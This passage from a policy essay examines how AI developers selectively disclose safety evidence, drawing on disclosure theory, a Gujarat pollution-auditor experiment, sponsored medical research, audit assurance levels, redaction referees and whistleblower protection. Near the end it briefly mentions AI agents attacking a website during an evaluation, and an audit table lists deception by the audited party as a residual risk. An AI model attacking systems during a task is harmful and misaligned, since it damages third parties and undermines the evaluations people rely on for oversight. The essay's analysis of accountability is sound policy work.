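Suppose a quarter of the companies have to keep quiet for an innocent reason, whatever their score, and citizens can't tell which ones they are. The other companies will publish scores above 33 and hide those below. Out of 100 companies, 25 are then silent for innocent reasons, with an average score of 50, and another 25 are hiding scores that average about 17. The 50 silent companies average 33, so a company with a score of 20 looks better if it says nothing.

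If q is the share of companies with an innocent reason, the cut-off is 100 × √q / (1 + √q).

| Companies with an innocent reason for silence | Score below which the others hide |
|---|---|
| 25% | 33 |
| 4% | 17 |
| 1% | 9 |

Even a few real secrets therefore help many companies hide unfavorable information. The innocent companies lose too, because citizens rate them at 33 when their true average is 50.

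Anthropic said it redacted details in November because they could help other developers go faster. That reason could apply equally to reassuring and alarming evidence, so readers could not tell which kind was missing. Assuming the worst would be unfair if Anthropic was sincere, but drawing no conclusion from the redactions would reward any company that used the same reason as an excuse.

### Changing who pays the auditor

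The best evidence on reforming auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had needed a yearly audit from a private firm, which they chose and paid themselves.

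The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported measurements they had not taken.

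The sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more, up to 52,500 rupees an audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

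Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The new system reduced false reports by 80%, to roughly 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from choosing more honest auditors.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk of action by the regulator. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, a research network to which all four researchers belong, reports a 28% fall in emissions. According to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, the regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, and plants pay a fixed cost.

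The experiment tested all four parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. A plant could still bribe an assigned auditor if nobody checked the readings, and repeat checks would do little if plants could keep hiring lenient auditors.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

The Gujarat auditors were often careless or dishonest, but nobody has shown that the evaluators who test AI models are. Medical research may be a closer comparison, because a sponsored study can follow good methods and still favour the sponsor. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues (2017), combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

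| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

For example, if half of the other studies had favourable results, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the sponsored studies did. The figures on harms are too uncertain to support a conclusion.

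The usual checks on methods did not explain the difference. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). Bias could still enter through the choice of research question or comparison treatment. Companies might also fund more promising drugs, so the difference may not all be due to bias. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

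The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI. The conclusions of sponsored studies were less likely to match their results. Simula made a similar complaint about Anthropic, saying it had put bad findings beneath a reassuring headline. An evaluator who checked only whether each test was sound would miss this mismatch.

### Pooled money and assigned evaluators

A similar system for AI would collect money from developers and use it to pay evaluators whom someone else assigned. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list several possible payers, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, business customers in high-stakes fields and an industry-wide levy. They do not recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work. (Contributors to their proposal include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could benefit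 if demand for evaluators grew.)

The reform would reduce an evaluator's fear of losing a client. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake. After the Enron scandal, the United States set up a body to supervise auditors, but companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

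Pooled money could also reduce bias toward overstating risk. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evaluators' close ties to safety-minded funders and policy groups create visible conflicts of interest. A levy on the whole industry would make evaluators less dependent on donors who already believe that AI is dangerous, though it would not change what the evaluators believe.

Audits would cost the largest developers relatively little. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $1 million or more for a moderately thorough audit, which is tiny compared with Anthropic's share offering. Finding enough skilled auditors would be harder. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, whereas Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in evaluating the safety of frontier AI, most of them at a handful of organisations. The draw would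 also have to take place within each speciality, because a purely random one might send experts on deception to assess biological weapons.

AI evaluators' work would also be harder to check than the pollution readings in Gujarat. A second team could repeat a fifth of the hacking tests, much as engineers there repeated the readings, and the pool could reward evaluators whose results were confirmed. But nobody can check an estimate of the chance of catastrophe this way. METR already takes no payment from developers, so pooled money would change little for it unless evaluators also gained a right of access to the models they were assigned.

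### Access by right, and levels of assurance

A law could give evaluators a right of access to developers' models. This would limit a developer's power to decide who examines its models and what they see, and evaluators could criticise a company without fear of losing access to its next model. The law would also have to let evaluators publish their findings, since otherwise their work would help the company or the government far more than the public.

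The EU's Code of Practice requires developers that sign it to get independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. But signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January.

They propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
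| 1, limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or slightly longer, and mostly takes the company's word for the rest | Gaps between written policy and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests, interviewing staff and checking that the tested model is the one on sale | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
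| 3, high | Works with the company for years and can examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Monitors continuously, with several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. They considered level 3 very difficult at the time and level 4 infeasible.

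The levels address the common misunderstanding that "independently tested" always means the same thing. For example, AISI could not properly check the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards, but a level 2 auditor should be able to. METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of level 2, such as staff interviews and unpublished data, but METR did not test the strongest models itself. A citizen who saw a level beside each verdict would know how much the evaluator had taken on trust.

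Besides the fees in the table, deeper access takes up staff time, because employees have to answer auditors' questions. It also increases the risk of leaks, since more people can see a model's weights or a company's training methods. Brundage and colleagues suggest limiting that risk by having auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. A high level doesn't mean the model is safe, since an auditor could be very confident that a company's safeguards are poor. A careless headline writer might still present "level 3" as a safety rating.

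Outside researchers need permission to test models for faults. Developers' terms of use can forbid such tests, so researchers who run them risk losing their accounts or being sued. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes a proposed safe harbour, modelled on cybersecurity law, that would legally protect good-faith research. Developers could promise much the same protection in their terms of use at almost no cost, but researchers would still have access only to models that are already public.

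Adding sources does not always give the public more information. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that in some settings, people with private information reveal less when other parties are also informed, or when the audience gets better information from outside. For instance, a developer might not discuss awkward subjects and rely on evaluators to cover them. This is a reason to keep the developer's duty to publish even if outside testing becomes compulsory.

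### A referee for redactions

Dye's reasoning suggests that citizens can judge a company's redactions without reading its trade secrets, as long as someone they trust confirms that the secrets are real. The company can then no longer use trade secrecy as an excuse for other redactions.

Anthropic already gives reasons for its redactions, and METR checked those in the company's 2025 pilot report. A public rule could require the same of every developer and let a referee overrule redactions. Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration when an auditor and a company disagree about redactions. They also want auditors to draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This would apply Grossman and Milgrom's argument, with auditors noticing on the public's behalf when a company withholds information.

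The rule could set different limits on redactions depending on the reason for them. A referee might let a company permanently remove instructions for a weapon, but hide a training method for only a year. If an exact figure would reveal too much, the referee could require a range instead. In August, Anthropic could have published "between 1.5 and 2.5 times" (illustrative figures) without revealing how it reached its estimate.

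Disputes would take time, and a referee's mistake could expose something dangerous or reduce a company's lead. The referee would need technical staff, who would probably come from the same small group of experts as everyone else. The rule would also cover only evidence that a company had written down and then removed, so a company could avoid the referee by never recording an awkward finding.

### One page for the public

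In their proposal, Brundage and colleagues also ask for a standard public summary of each audit, giving its scope, level of assurance and conclusions. For most readers the summary will be the whole document, so it could usefully fit on one page and answer the same questions for every company:

- What is the worst harm the evaluator considers plausible, and how likely is it?
- What was the most worrying result?
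- Which model and which version did the evaluator test?
- Who chose and paid the evaluator?
- What did the company withhold, and did a referee agree?
- What change to the model would make these conclusions out of date?

If every developer's page answered the same questions in the same order, developers couldn't put good news first, and readers could compare two of them without mistaking a rating of hacking ability for a rating of overall danger. The drug facts box gives reason to hope that ordinary readers could use such a page, though nobody seems to have tested one for catastrophic risk.

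Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company could publish the summary while the auditor attests that it is fair. It would probably be better for the auditor to write it, because the conclusions of sponsored medical studies often differed from their results. The company could correct factual errors and add a short reply.

The page would be easy to produce, but developers would learn to do well on whatever it covered. A single standard could also give a false impression of precision, much as letter grades do. The summary cannot be more reliable than the tests behind it.

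### Protection for people who speak up

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its documents. Bommasani and colleagues discuss whistleblower protection, disclosure and outside evaluation as ways to fill gaps in public information. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues propose confidential channels for employees to reach auditors and, at the highest level of assurance, rewards for reporting things like hidden computing power.

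Protecting insiders who speak out makes dishonesty riskier even if nobody ever uses the protection, because an executive thinking of hiding a result has to consider that anyone who has seen it might disclose it. Protection would also help people like Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his shares to stay free to criticise OpenAI.

The main drawback of protecting employees who report dangers is that some reports will be wrong or malicious, and an employee who reports a real danger may also leak confidential information. Rewards could make both problems more common. Reporting to a regulator or an auditor, who can check the claim before anything becomes public, is less risky than reporting to a newspaper. But protection doesn't help when no employee has noticed the danger, and a worried engineer may explain the problem to citizens no better than a system card does.

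### Seven policy options

Ezell and Bucknall set out seven kinds of policy to counter the ways companies manage information about risk. Several overlap with the proposals above. Each could take many forms, and the table gives only examples.

| Option | Distortion it could reduce | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better scientific oversight, such as outside review of a safety study's design | Convenient questions and methods | Slower research | Studies that the company never submits |
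| Changes to liability and immunity, such as damages for hiding a known danger | Denial and silence | More lawsuits, and less candour in writing | Harm too great for any company to pay for |
| Risk assessment by outsiders | Companies judging their own products | Fees, staff time and possible leaks | The outsiders' own interests and beliefs |
| Limits on confidentiality, such as a time limit on redactions | Secrecy as cover for bad news | Some loss of trade secrets | Evidence too dangerous ever to publish |
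| Protection for people who report risks | Suppression inside the company | False alarms and leaks | Dangers that nobody has noticed |
| Wider legal privileges, such as keeping some internal safety studies out of court | Fear of research that might help someone sue | Victims may lose evidence they need | Whether the public sees the study |
| Compulsory experiments | Failure to look for a danger | Computing power and staff time, perhaps on the wrong tests | Biased interpretation of the results |

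Some of these policies work against each other. Tougher liability punishes companies that hid a known danger, but it also makes it legally riskier for companies to learn about dangers. Wider legal privilege encourages companies to investigate, but it may keep the findings from people the product has hurt. A compromise would be to protect a study from use in lawsuits only if the company promptly gives it to a regulator.

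### When a company would rather not know

Nearly all of these reforms face the objection that forced disclosure discourages companies from looking for risks. A developer that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to run a test that might embarrass it.

*Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) models a sender that decides how closely to study a question before reporting on it. If a less detailed study is always possible and always cheaper, the sender has no reason to pay for information it would later withhold. It therefore shares everything it knows, but it may have chosen to learn little. By this reasoning, a company could answer every question honestly and still leave the public almost as ignorant as a company that hid its results.

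A duty to publish is most likely to reduce developers' research on harms that fall mainly on other people, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. It is less likely to reduce research on faults that would drive customers away, since developers will want to find those anyway.

A duty to report accidents can have a similar weakness. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but the Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the duty depends on how one reads a single definition. OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages, and the institute thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. It recommends a reading closer to the law's purpose and stronger incentives to report voluntarily. A low count of reported incidents could also mean that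 a company's monitoring is weak.

Regulators can respond by requiring a search for risks as well as disclosure of the findings. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* argues that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and discuss risks, because waiting for strong evidence means neglecting risks that nobody has examined. A law could specify the questions and require an assigned evaluator to answer them. The one-page summary could then list any tests the company had not allowed, and citizens could treat those missing tests as a bad sign.

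This makes it hard for a company to avoid a question that a regulator has thought of, but it doesn't help with questions that regulators haven't thought of. Few regulators in 2024 would have thought to require a test of whether a swarm of AI agents would attack a website during an evaluation. Developers' own researchers are often the first who could notice such a danger, so regulators would still need to leave them some reason to look.
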